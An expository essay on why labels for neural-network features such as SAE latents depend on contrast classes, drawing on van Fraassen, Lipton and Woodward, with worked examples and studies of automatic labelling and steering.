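# Why the meaning of a neural network feature depends on contrasts, and whether any interpretation of it can be complete

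## Features, labels and the argument in outline

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers pick out parts of a trained model and try to say in ordinary words what those parts do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits this work into three stages: breaking the network into parts, describing each part, and testing the descriptions. The result is often a short claim such as "this part of the model represents French".

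Claims like that matter because, if some part of a model represents French, or deceit, or the harmfulness of a request, engineers could watch that part to monitor the model and alter it to control the model. But somebody chose the description "French", and a description has content only because it excludes something. "French" might exclude English, or Spanish, or every other language. The alternatives against which someone asks a question or chooses a description are its *contrast class*. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have supplied the parts of an argument that starts from the contrast class and concludes that an interpretation of a model cannot guarantee that altering the model will have no side effects, or that no input will get past its safety training.

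### Activations, units and labels

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. A list of *d* numbers is a vector, or a point in a space with *d* dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that interpretability researchers often use, *d* is 4,096 for the main activation that passes from layer to layer.

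In some parts of the network each number is the output of a single *neuron*, so the simplest way to divide up the model is neuron by neuron. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as responding strongly to two or more distinct concepts and affecting the model's behaviour on each. Researchers therefore also look at directions. A direction is a fixed vector φ in activation space, and the product φ·h measures how far an activation h points that way. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, uses the name "linear representation hypothesis" for the idea that features correspond to such directions. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

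A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for finding candidate directions. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite activations of the first:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

The formula on the left is the encoder. It multiplies the activation h by a matrix, adds a constant, and applies σ, typically a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The result, z, is a much longer list than h, and nearly all its entries are zero. Each entry is a *latent*. The decoder, on the right, gives every latent a direction of its own (one column of W<sub>out</sub>) and adds up the directions of the active latents, each weighted by its value, to get ĥ, an approximation of h. In the standard version, training pushes down two quantities at once:

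$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the error in the copy. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which penalizes the SAE for every latent it uses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reducing one term tends to increase the other, which is why, as *Methodological disaster zone* points out, an SAE is in practice always lossy. An activation equals a sum of a few directions plus a remainder that the dictionary doesn't capture.

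Neurons are still useful units of analysis, even now that SAEs exist. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks, which transform each token's activation separately, are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. In this report, a *unit* is whatever part of the network someone assigns a feature to: a neuron, a direction, a latent, or a group of these. A *feature* is the property, such as "text is in French", that the network supposedly represents or computes. The literature often uses "feature" for both. Barez and colleagues use it for a geometric structure in activation space, while Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, use it for an entry in an SAE's dictionary. That usage makes it hard to ask whether a given latent matches a feature, or whether networks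 contain features as separate items at all. The title of *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* refers to doubt that they do.

A unit's *label* is the short description that someone attaches to it. The largest SAE that the AI company Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model had about 34 million latents, so language models write the labels instead of people. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey this practice in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Ronge and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A program collects passages on which the latent is active and prompts a language model for a description that covers them. Then a language model uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. This procedure does not measure the latent's effect on the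 model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* points out that certain inputs trigger a unit, and that the unit in turn promotes or suppresses concepts in what the model goes on to write. A label could reasonably describe either the unit's triggers or its effects.

Two labelling runs can also disagree about the same latent. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of open models, lists two labels for latent 89241 in one SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B. One is "contrast". The other, produced by a different method and language model, covers only technical mentions of contrast in imaging or visualization. Testing the latent on an essay that sets one novelist "in contrast" to another would help decide between the labels, because we would expect the latent to be active there only if the broader label is right.

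### One unit, four readings

Suppose a researcher runs a large collection of English web pages through a model and finds a unit that fires (takes a high value) on French text. It fires most strongly on short phrases, such as *je ne sais quoi* in a film review or the name of a dish on a menu. The label "French" fits these phrases, but so do "a Romance language" and "not English". "A switch of language" fits too, because each phrase interrupts an English sentence.

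The readings are easy to tell apart once the right inputs are on the table:

| Input | "French" | "A Romance language" | "Not English" | "A switch of language" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First French words after an English sentence | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| Middle of a long French article | fires | fires | fires | silent |
| Middle of a long Spanish article | silent | fires | fires | silent |
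| Middle of a long German article | silent | silent | fires | silent |
| First English words after a French passage | silent | silent | silent | fires |

Only the top row resembles the researcher's evidence, and all four readings agree there. Scoring the labels on more pages from the same collection would do little to distinguish them, because those pages resemble the top row too. A long German article would eliminate at least one reading, whether or not the unit responded to it. Even the full table doesn't test some readings, such as "a phrase that an English writer would put in italics", and each of those needs its own row.

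Some researchers define features by contrasts from the start. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) specifies a feature by a pair of possible next words in the same context, such as "she" and "he", and learns a direction from the difference. A pairwise version of the method learns what separates two particular classes, and a one-sided version learns what distinguishes a single class from all the valid alternatives. Applied to languages, the pairwise version would give a direction for French versus English, and the one-sided version would give a direction for French versus everything else in the data. There is no reason to expect these directions to be the same, though both would naturally be labelled "French".

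### Circuits, steering, editing and jailbreaks

Units work together. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to produce a given behaviour. In the induction circuit, two attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) together let a model continue a pattern from its prompt. A circuit for continuing a French text might run from units that detect French word endings, through the French unit, to units that make French words more likely in the output.

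Researchers who think they know what a unit does usually want to test that belief. *Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. With an SAE, the experimenter can instead fix one latent at a chosen value. Ronge and colleagues recount an Anthropic demonstration in which the team held a "transit infrastructure" latent at five times its maximum. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model changed its answer from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". *Editing* permanently changes the model's weights, or permanently removes a unit, to alter one piece of behaviour or knowledge.

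A *side effect* is any change in behaviour that the person steering or editing the model did not intend. The choice of label affects which side effects that person expects. Suppose a company wants its model to stop answering in French and deletes the unit labelled "French". If that label is right, the deletion may have only the intended effect. If the unit stands for "a Romance language", the model's Spanish and Italian may also get worse. If it marks a switch of language, the model may still write fluent French but do worse on bilingual documents. The evidence from English web pages fits all three readings, so it can't be used to predict which result will follow.

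A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Here too, a label can lead people to promise too much. If engineers find a unit for "harmful request" and show that boosting it makes the model refuse, they may hope that a permanent boost will stop every jailbreak, including those nobody has written yet.

### The argument in steps

1. **Explanations answer contrastive questions.** To explain why the unit fired on a French phrase is to explain why it fired there rather than somewhere else. "Rather than on the English words around it" and "rather than on a Spanish phrase" can call for different answers.
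2. **A label selects one candidate among many.** Several descriptions fit any finite record of when a unit fires and what it affects. Whoever writes the label picks one, and the alternatives in view shape the pick.
3. **An intervention compares the model with a chosen alternative.** To switch a unit off, an experimenter must write some *replacement value* in place of its activation, such as zero or an average. The measured effect is the difference between the original run and that altered run.
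4. **Units and circuits can be chosen in several ways.** Different methods divide the same network differently, and more than one division may pass the tests.
5. **So an interpretation has a scope**, namely the inputs, interventions and alternatives over which someone has tested it.
6. **So an interpretation does not by itself support promises outside that scope.** "This edit will change nothing else" and "no prompt will jailbreak this model" are both promises of that kind.

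The argument draws on the philosophy of explanation, theories of representation and interpretability research, and no single author appears to have made all of it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, come nearest, although they do not start from contrastive questions. They sort claims about models by the evidence each one needs. It is harder to show that changing an activation changes refusal than to show that the two occur together, and harder still to show that a particular change would have produced a refusal on a particular prompt. On their account, an experimenter who overwrites an activation and sees more refusals has learned that this intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but has not necessarily found *the* refusal mechanism or a result that will carry over to novel jailbreaks.

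Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They call these potential gaps between claim and evidence because the figure depends on how they ranked verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which different authors use more or less strictly.

A reader can accept some steps of the argument and reject others. Someone who thinks that some explanations are not contrastive can still accept that experimenters choose replacement values. A reader can also grant that labels are underdetermined today but deny that they must stay so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how faithfully an explanation fits a model is well defined. On that view, the French unit may have a best description, and researchers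 need to find the inputs that reveal it.

The warning about promises might follow even without the four premises, since no finite set of tests covers every possible prompt. The premises add a reason to doubt the description even within the tested range. The researcher with the English web pages may predict the unit's behaviour on such pages perfectly and still have the wrong label.

The steps also differ in how well the evidence supports them. The claim that an intervention needs a replacement value is nearly true by definition. The claim that several circuits can pass the same tests is empirical, and *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* demonstrates it on a small scale. In a toy network far simpler than a language model, several candidate subcircuits scored perfectly on two tests that swapped their activations between a clean and a corrupted run. Two more tests, aimed at the rest of the network,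 singled out one set of nodes, but versions of that set with different connections still tied. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines more generally whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation for a fixed behaviour.

The final step includes the words "by itself" because interpretations can still be good evidence about untested cases, as results elsewhere in science are, and an extra premise, such as a proof or a well-supported assumption about how the network is built, could support a stronger claim. How often interpretations fail without such a premise is a separate question, and the early evidence is not reassuring. When Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, basic steering worked, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context. *From Isolation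 to Entanglement* (2025) found that current methods recover representations that occupy separate subspaces, but that steering one of them often affects several unrelated concepts.

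## Explanation as an answer to "why this rather than that?"

The first step of the argument is that explanations answer contrastive questions. This idea arose from the problem that most events have too many causes. The philosopher David Lewis lists several for a single car crash: an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. All of them helped cause the crash, but a road engineer and a judge who both ask why it happened will want different items from the list.

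Fred Dretske's 1972 article "Contrastive Statements" is about how stressing a word affects meaning, and he held that it also affects explanation. If we ask "Why did the unit fire on the *French* phrase?", we want to know what was special about the phrase. If we instead stress the unit, as in "Why did *this unit* fire on the French phrase?", we want to know what sets it apart from its neighbours. Both questions are about the same event, but an answer to one may be useless as an answer to the other.

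Alan Garfinkel made a similar point in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with an apocryphal story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* retells the story and explains that the priest is asking why Sutton robs rather than earning an honest living. Sutton's reply may well be true, but it doesn't answer the priest because it explains why he robs banks rather than corner stores.

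### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, which comes from his book *The Scientific Image*, turned these observations into a theory. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and he identifies the question with three things:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

P<sub>k</sub> is the *topic*, the proposition the asker wants explained. X is the *contrast class*, a set of propositions that includes the topic and its alternatives. R is the *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of factor can count as a reason. Two people can use the same words to ask different questions if they have a different X or R in mind.

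His example for R is the circulation of the blood. We can explain why blood circulates by giving a mechanism, "because the heart pumps it", or a function, "to bring oxygen to the tissues". Questions about a network have the same ambiguity. Someone who asks why a unit fires on French may want to know which earlier units drive it, or how training came to produce such a unit. Specifying the contrast as "French rather than Spanish" doesn't settle which of these they are asking.

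An answer has the form "P<sub>k</sub>, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". According to van Fraassen, anyone who gives such an answer claims that the topic is true, that every other member of X is false, that A is true, and that A is relevant in the sense fixed by R. The second claim matters for interpretability because it means that the unit's behavior limits which of a researcher's questions have correct answers. If the French unit from the previous section also fires on Spanish, then "Why does it fire on French rather than Spanish?" has no correct answer, because the question falsely presupposes that the unit doesn't fire on Spanish.

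Van Fraassen also gives an account, of which he says he is less confident, of what makes one answer better than another. It depends partly on how far the answer A *favours* the topic over its alternatives, and he shows that A can do this while making the topic less likely. Suppose ten possibilities, including the topic, each have a probability of 0.099. If A lowers the topic to 0.090 and the other nine to almost nothing, the topic is slightly less probable than before but now far more probable than any of the alternatives.

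### Causes that make a difference

Van Fraassen's theory puts no limit on the relevance relation R. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that without one, anything could count as an explanation. If R admits dates, then "because someone published the page on a Tuesday" is a relevant answer to why a unit fired. Van Fraassen could add constraints on R to rule out such answers, but Kitcher and Salmon argue that he would then have to accept that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe. He doesn't want to accept that.

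Causal accounts of explanation accept objective constraints. Lipton observes in *Making a Difference* that the same cause can explain an event relative to one alternative, or *foil*, but not another. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India, rather than another country that also had a drought, has a famine. The government's failure to store food might explain that. Lipton's *Difference Condition* requires an answer to "why P rather than Q?" to name a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the case where Q didn't happen.

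The word "corresponding" is important here. Lewis had proposed a different test, on which a good answer cites a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. For example, he explained his decision to visit Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by an invitation from Monash. Lipton points out that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it wouldn't have caused a trip to Oxford. But it would no longer explain the choice, because Oxford would have sent a corresponding invitation.

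Lipton admits he has no general definition of "corresponding". Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that absence is obviously irrelevant. Lavelle and Botterill, in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, amend his condition to address why only a few of the indefinitely many absences explain anything. With neural networks the problem is sometimes easier. If a researcher runs one model on two prompts, the event corresponding to a given unit's activation in the first run is the same unit's activation in the second. She still has to decide which words in the two prompts correspond, and this gets difficult when the prompts differ in length or word order.

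A well-chosen foil also helps control for other factors. Lipton notes that whatever the effect and the foil share is held fixed, including similarities nobody has noticed. This is a good reason to compare a French sentence with its English translation rather than an arbitrary English sentence. The two have roughly the same subject matter, so a difference in the unit's activity is less likely to come from the topic.

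He adds that comparing two cases is often a substitute for an experiment we'd prefer but can't do. We compare Smith, who has a disease, with Jones, who doesn't, because we can't compare Smith with a version of himself who stayed healthy. Researchers who study networks can do this kind of experiment by running the same model on the same prompt again with one internal value changed.

James Woodward's theory of explanation takes experiments of this sort as its model. For Woodward, an explanation must let us answer *what-if-things-had-been-different questions*: it must show how the outcome would have changed if someone had intervened on the factors it cites. Tuesday publication fails this test if changing the date, and nothing else, leaves the unit's activation where it was. Suppose instead that a unit's activation y depends on the activation a of one earlier unit:

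$$y = \max(0,\ 2a - 1)$$

If a is 3, then y is 5. The formula also implies that y would have been 3 if a had been 2, and 0 if a had been 0. We can therefore use it to answer both "why 5 rather than 3?" and "why 5 rather than 0?".

Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock added in 2003 that explanations can be deeper or shallower, depending on the range of such questions they answer. A researcher who had only seen values of a between 1 and 4 might propose the simpler rule y = 2a − 1. It fits everything she observed exactly and correctly predicts the results of many interventions. But it gives −1 when someone sets a to 0, and the true value is 0. The simpler rule explains less because it holds over a smaller range, whatever the researcher is interested in.

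### Weight of evidence

Van Fraassen declined to propose a formula for how far an answer favours its topic. For a pair of alternatives, one already existed. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the *weight of evidence* to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and credit I. J. Good with making it popular. The weight that evidence e gives to a hypothesis h over an alternative h′ is

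$$\text{woe}(h/h' : e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid h')}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the weight of evidence is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the odds of h against h′. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, by which the log odds after seeing e equal the log odds before plus the weight of evidence.

An example in Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, shows why the alternative matters. A classifier reads a short biography and predicts a profession. The biography says that Dr. Ismaili has 25 years of experience, is affiliated with a medical center and specializes in oral and maxillofacial surgery, and the predicted profession is dentist. Let e be the mention of a medical center, and suppose, purely for illustration, that it occurs in 30% of dentists' biographies, 30% of surgeons' and 0.1% of accountants'. The table gives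 the weight of evidence for "dentist" against several alternatives:

| Alternative to "dentist" | P(e) under the alternative | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.001 | 8.2 bits |
| Surgeon | 0.30 | 0 bits |
| Anyone else, if half are accountants and half surgeons | 0.1505 | 1.0 bit |
| Anyone else, if 99% are accountants and 1% surgeons | 0.00399 | 6.2 bits |

The top two rows show the effect of the foil. The phrase favours dentist over accountant by a factor of 300 but does not help the classifier distinguish dentist from surgeon. The classifier would need something like the word "oral" to do that.

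The lower rows show the result of comparing dentists with everybody else to answer "why dentist?", a question that names no foil. The answer ranges from 1 bit to 6.2 bits depending on who else is in the data. So, at least on this measure, the answer still depends on the alternatives when the foil is left out, but whoever put the dataset together chooses them.

A large weight of evidence doesn't by itself make the hypothesis likely. If the data contained ten times as many accountants as dentists, the odds after reading the phrase would be 30 to 1 in favour of dentist, down from 300 to 1. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues think users should see these starting odds separately, because people tend to neglect them. They interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who were using their tool. Most could answer questions with it, but they had trouble with the idea of prior class probabilities.

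The same team wants explanations to be contrastive and also *exhaustive*, meaning that they justify rejecting every alternative. With many classes, a user can't take in all these justifications at once, so the team's algorithm rules out alternatives in groups. For a medical diagnosis, the explanation might first give the reasons for favouring viral over bacterial diseases, and then the reasons for favouring flu over other viruses. The explanation covers every alternative on the list, but someone has to write the list and decide how to group it.

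Weight of evidence measures support, not causation. The medical-center phrase could favour dentist by 8.2 bits in the data even if the classifier ignored the phrase. Finding out whether the classifier uses it requires changing the phrase to see whether the output changes.

### Contrast as a method for classifiers

This is what Jacovi and colleagues did. Their method works on the last step of a classifier, where the model turns an activation h into one score per class. Each class i has a fixed vector w<sub>i</sub>, and its score is w<sub>i</sub>·h. The model prefers the predicted class y\* to a foil y′ when the difference between the scores is positive, and this difference depends only on how far h points along one direction:

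$$u = w_{y^*} - w_{y'}, \qquad C(h) = \frac{uu^{\top}}{u^{\top}u}\,h$$

C(h) keeps only the part of h that lies along u, which is exactly the information the last layer uses to choose between the two classes. Changing the foil changes u, and therefore which part of the activation C(h) keeps.

To test a factor, the team masked it in the text or removed it from the activation, and then measured how the balance between the two classes shifted:

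$$\delta = \frac{p_{y^*}}{p_{y^*}+p_{y'}} - \frac{q_{y^*}}{q_{y^*}+q_{y'}}$$

Here p stands for the model's probabilities before the change and q for its probabilities after. All other classes drop out.

They applied this to RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, after training it to predict professions from biographies. About 90% of the paralegals in the data were women. Masking names and pronouns reduced the model's preference for "paralegal" over "attorney" by 10.5 percentage points on average, but its preference for "paralegal" over "composer" by only 0.02 points. An auditor who compared "paralegal" only with "composer" would have concluded that names and pronouns hardly mattered.

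A second task gave a similar pattern. The model had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models often rely on a shortcut here, predicting "follows" when the two sentences share words. Removing information about shared words shifted the balance between "follows" and "neither" by 0.433, but shifted the balance between "follows" and "contradicts" by only 0.006.

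The results also suggest that explanations without a stated foil may have a hidden one. For a few of the model's mistakes, the team identified the most influential words without a foil and with different foils. The words found without a foil usually matched those found with one of the foils, often the correct class. The team chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

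The method considers only one foil at a time. When it removes a concept such as gender from an activation, it removes only what a linear classifier can detect. Even if removing the concept changes nothing, the concept may still have mattered in an earlier layer. Jacovi and colleagues also explicitly set aside the question of why a particular neuron has a particular activation, which is the kind of question that mechanistic interpretability researchers ask.

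Jacovi and colleagues used a contrast to explain a decision between already defined classes. Later work has applied contrasts to the model's internals. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, the 2026 paper that learns directions from pairs of possible next words, uses a contrast to define the feature itself.

In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues draw on a different part of van Fraassen's philosophy. They want a single theory of a black-box classifier that can answer many questions, instead of a new explanation for each one. Their algorithm divides the input space into labelled boxes, such as "if feature 1 is between 2 and 5, the output is class A", and redraws a box whenever a new observation contradicts it. They accept that two theories may fit all the observations equally well, in which case the user may choose the more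 useful one. But they don't think matching the classifier's outputs is enough to show how it reached them, so they also use an attribution method, which estimates which input features mattered to each prediction, to restrict which features can define a box.

### Can we do without the contrast?

The philosophers Dennis Temple and David-Hillel Ruben hold that the contrastive question "why P rather than Q?" means the same as the ordinary question "why P and not-Q?". If they are right, the contrast is part of the fact to be explained, and explanation needs no special theory of contrast classes.

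Lipton argues that we can explain why P occurred rather than Q even when P doesn't rule out Q, which is often the case. For example, Smith having paresis, a late complication of syphilis, doesn't prevent Jones from having it too. We can still explain why Smith rather than Jones has it by pointing out that only Smith had untreated syphilis. Lipton therefore rejects what he calls the exclusion model, which he associates with Temple. In that model, we explain why P occurred and then observe that P ruled out Q.

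Temple and Ruben can reply that their conjunction only requires an explanation of both halves, and doesn't require P to exclude Q. But explaining both halves may be harder than explaining the contrast. Untreated syphilis distinguishes Smith from Jones even if it isn't enough to guarantee paresis. A full explanation of both halves may also be less useful. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke and an all-knowing being who completely derives the smoke from laws and initial conditions. The derivation may list many causes that the car also needs to run. A mechanic wants to know why the car is smoking *rather than running normally*, because the answer identifies something she can fix without disabling the engine.

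A defender of the reduction could say that the complete derivation contains the mechanic's answer and that she only needs help finding it. I don't think the argument about neural networks depends on settling this dispute.

Even if "why this rather than that?" can be reduced to "why this and not that?", "why did the unit fire on French and not on Spanish?" and "why did it fire on French and not on English?" still have different answers. The asker still chooses the contrast, which is now the second half of the conjunction.

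According to Gijsbers (2018), any theory of explanation can treat the thing explained as either a contrast or a single fact. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that some explanations of machine-learning models aren't contrastive. If a model is a linear formula with a few variables, writing down the formula explains its outputs. The formula determines what the output would have been for any other input, so nobody needs to choose an alternative for comparison first.

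This is a good objection to the claim that *all* explanations are contrastive. It is weaker for large networks, because Räz also requires that people can grasp an explanation. The weights of a language model determine its response to every input, so anyone who has them can answer a what-if question by running the model. But a list of billions of weights doesn't give anyone an understanding of the model, just as a complete causal history, which Peter Railton called an ideal explanatory text, wouldn't help the mechanic. A shorter explanation has to leave things out, and a contrast is one way to decide what to leave out.

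Räz also has a practical worry that a foil can hide what most needs explaining. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks what she would have to change to get a different result. If the bank should have used a different model, an answer about her income won't show that, because she asked only about changes she could make under the existing one.

### What changes with the contrast

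Contextualism about explanation, which Christopher Pincock examined in 2018, is the view that what counts as an explanation depends on the context. It doesn't follow that the facts about a network also depend on the context, as a small version of the dentist example shows.

Suppose a classifier's last activation, h, has two numbers, one for medical content and one for dental content, and h = (3, 2) for Dr. Ismaili's biography. The class vectors are (1, 1) for dentist, (1, 0) for surgeon and (0, 0) for accountant, so the scores are 5, 3 and 0. Medical content supplies 3 of the 5 points by which dentist leads accountant, but none of the 2 points by which dentist leads surgeon. The question "How much did medical content contribute?" therefore has two correct answers, 3 and 0, for the same h and class vectors. Two people who disagree about the number can settle it by saying which alternative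 to dentist they have in mind.

The contrastive theory supports the claim that both the question and its correct answer depend on the contrast. For example, a researcher can report both the direction for French versus English and the direction for French versus every other language, and both reports can be true of the same model. The theory doesn't show that the network itself varies with the contrast, or that there is no fact about what a unit does. Defending that stronger claim would require another argument, perhaps one modelled on Quine's thesis that reference is indeterminate.

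This theory also doesn't directly cover the naming of features. Van Fraassen, Lipton and Woodward address why-questions, whereas a label such as "French" describes what a unit represents. The label gains a contrast when someone uses it in an explanation, such as "the unit fired because the text was French". Whether it had one before that depends on how labels get their meaning.

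## Naming a feature: how many readings fit the same evidence

Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" (1948), the founding paper of information theory, starts from the idea that a message informs us because the sender selected it from a set of possible messages. If the set contains N equally likely messages, receiving one provides log₂ N bits. The answer "yes" provides one bit if "no" was equally likely, but no information if the other person says "yes" to everything.

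How much information a label gives depends on the alternatives. Learning that a unit stands for French gives one bit if the only other candidate was English, and seven bits if there were 128 candidate languages, assuming all candidates were equally likely. The number of bits measures how much the label rules out. It doesn't tell us what "French" means, because Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory.

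### A count with ten attributes

Suppose a researcher describes every text by ten yes/no attributes, such as whether it is in French, is in italics or mentions food. Suppose also that each unit follows a rule that, for each attribute, requires a yes, requires a no or ignores the attribute. There are then 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 possible rules.

The researcher collects texts on which one unit fires. They are names of dishes on menus, and they share exactly four attribute values: they are all in French, in italics, short and about food. On each of the other six attributes, some texts have a yes and others a no, so the unit can't require either. It may require any combination of the four shared values, which leaves 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible rules. One requires all four values, and another requires none and fires on everything.

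More examples of French dishes in italics won't eliminate any rules from this list. The researcher needs texts on which the unit might be silent, and her choice matters a lot. If she tries a long English contract in plain type, which differs from those examples in all four values, and the unit is silent, she can eliminate only the rule "fires on everything". The other fifteen rules all predicted silence, so the weight of evidence between any two of them is zero bits.

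A text that leaves the unit silent eliminates every rule whose requirements it meets, which is 2<sup>k</sup> of the 16 rules if the text has k of the four shared values. The best tests are therefore near-misses, which change one shared value and keep the other three. She could try an italicized dish name in Spanish, a French dish name in plain type, a long French recipe in italics and a short French legal phrase in italics. If the unit stays silent on one of these, it requires the value she changed, and otherwise it doesn't. Either result halves the list, so four near-misses always reduce 16 rules to one.

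Near-misses, passages with exactly three of the four shared values, are rare in a random sample. If each value occurs independently in 1% of passages, about four passages in a million will be near-misses.

The count also depends heavily on what form of rule the researcher assumes. Ten yes/no attributes allow 1,024 different kinds of text. If the unit could fire or stay silent on each kind independently, there would be 2<sup>1024</sup> candidate functions, a number with 309 digits. Testing one kind of text halves the number of candidates. After 1,000 tests, 2<sup>24</sup> would remain, nearly 17 million, and they would be evenly split on whether the unit fires on each untested kind. The researcher can generalize from four near-misses only because she assumes that the unit follows a simple rule, and she needs some reason to believe that.

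She also needs the right list of attributes. A comment on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The direction is more active when the system is warmer and also when two gases mix. It has a single meaning, but the researcher has no word for it and so concludes that the direction must be polysemantic.

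### How a program writes and scores a label

In automatic labelling, a language model writes a unit's label from examples of where the unit fires, but methods differ in which examples they provide. *DECODE* (2026) uses 20 firing examples per latent, five from each of four bands of activation strength, so that the examples include weaker activations as well as the strongest. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a language model 10 random phrases on which the latent fires and 10 on which it doesn't, and ask it to label what the firing phrases have in common.

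A language model then scores the label on examples that the label-writer hasn't seen. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four ways of doing this:

| Method | What the scoring model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the unit's activation on each token from the label | Correlation between predicted and actual activations |
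| Detection | Sorts passages into firing and silent ones | How well it separates strongly firing passages from random silent ones |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | How well it separates correct marks from incorrect ones |
| Purity | Rates how well ordinary passages fit the label, from 0 to 2 | Whether the highest activations fall on passages that fit |

Detection needs silent passages because, as *DECODE* points out, the passages on which a unit fires can't show whether its label is specific. But most random silent passages are like the English contract. Suppose a unit fires on French but not on Spanish, and its label is "a Romance language". A scorer who tests the label on ten French passages and ten English ones will get all 20 right. If the ten silent passages are in Spanish instead, the scorer will get 10 right, which is no better than chance.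 If eight are in English and two in Spanish, the scorer will get 18 right. The score depends on which silent passages are chosen, even though the unit and its label are the same in all three tests.

Similar negatives don't help detect a label that is too narrow. If a unit fires on every Romance language but is labeled "French", every silent passage is in a non-Romance language, and the scorer will correctly mark it as not French. Only passages in other Romance languages, such as Spanish or Italian, reveal the mistake, and a mostly English corpus may not contain any.

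Negative examples, which don't activate the feature, also affect the label a language model writes. If the model sees French phrases that activate the feature and English phrases that don't, "French" and "foreign words" both fit. Adding Spanish and Italian phrases that don't activate the feature favors "French".

### The same neuron in different corpora

Researchers ran into this problem before sparse autoencoders were in use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, by looking at the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly in each of several datasets. Neuron 221 seemed to stand for a single simple concept on each of three datasets, but a different one each time. On average they found 2.5 patterns per neuron. Random directions in activation space produced the same illusion, so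 a clear pattern in the top examples was not good evidence that a direction was special.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The corpus determines which alternatives a labeller sees, so someone who had looked at only one dataset would have had a convincing label for neuron 221 and no sign that anything was wrong.

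van der Ben and colleagues measured how much current scores depend on choices of this kind. They took SAE latents from two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, and changed one part of the labelling process at a time. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

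A value near 1 means that each latent keeps roughly the same score when the process changes. A value near 0 means that the scores say almost nothing stable about individual latents, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives the value for Pythia first and then for Apertus:

| What they changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |
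| The model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| The random draw of firing examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| The corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |

So using different texts had a very large effect, while rewording a label had almost none. Pythia's mean detection score doesn't show the effect of the texts, since it stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora even as individual latents moved up and down the ranking.

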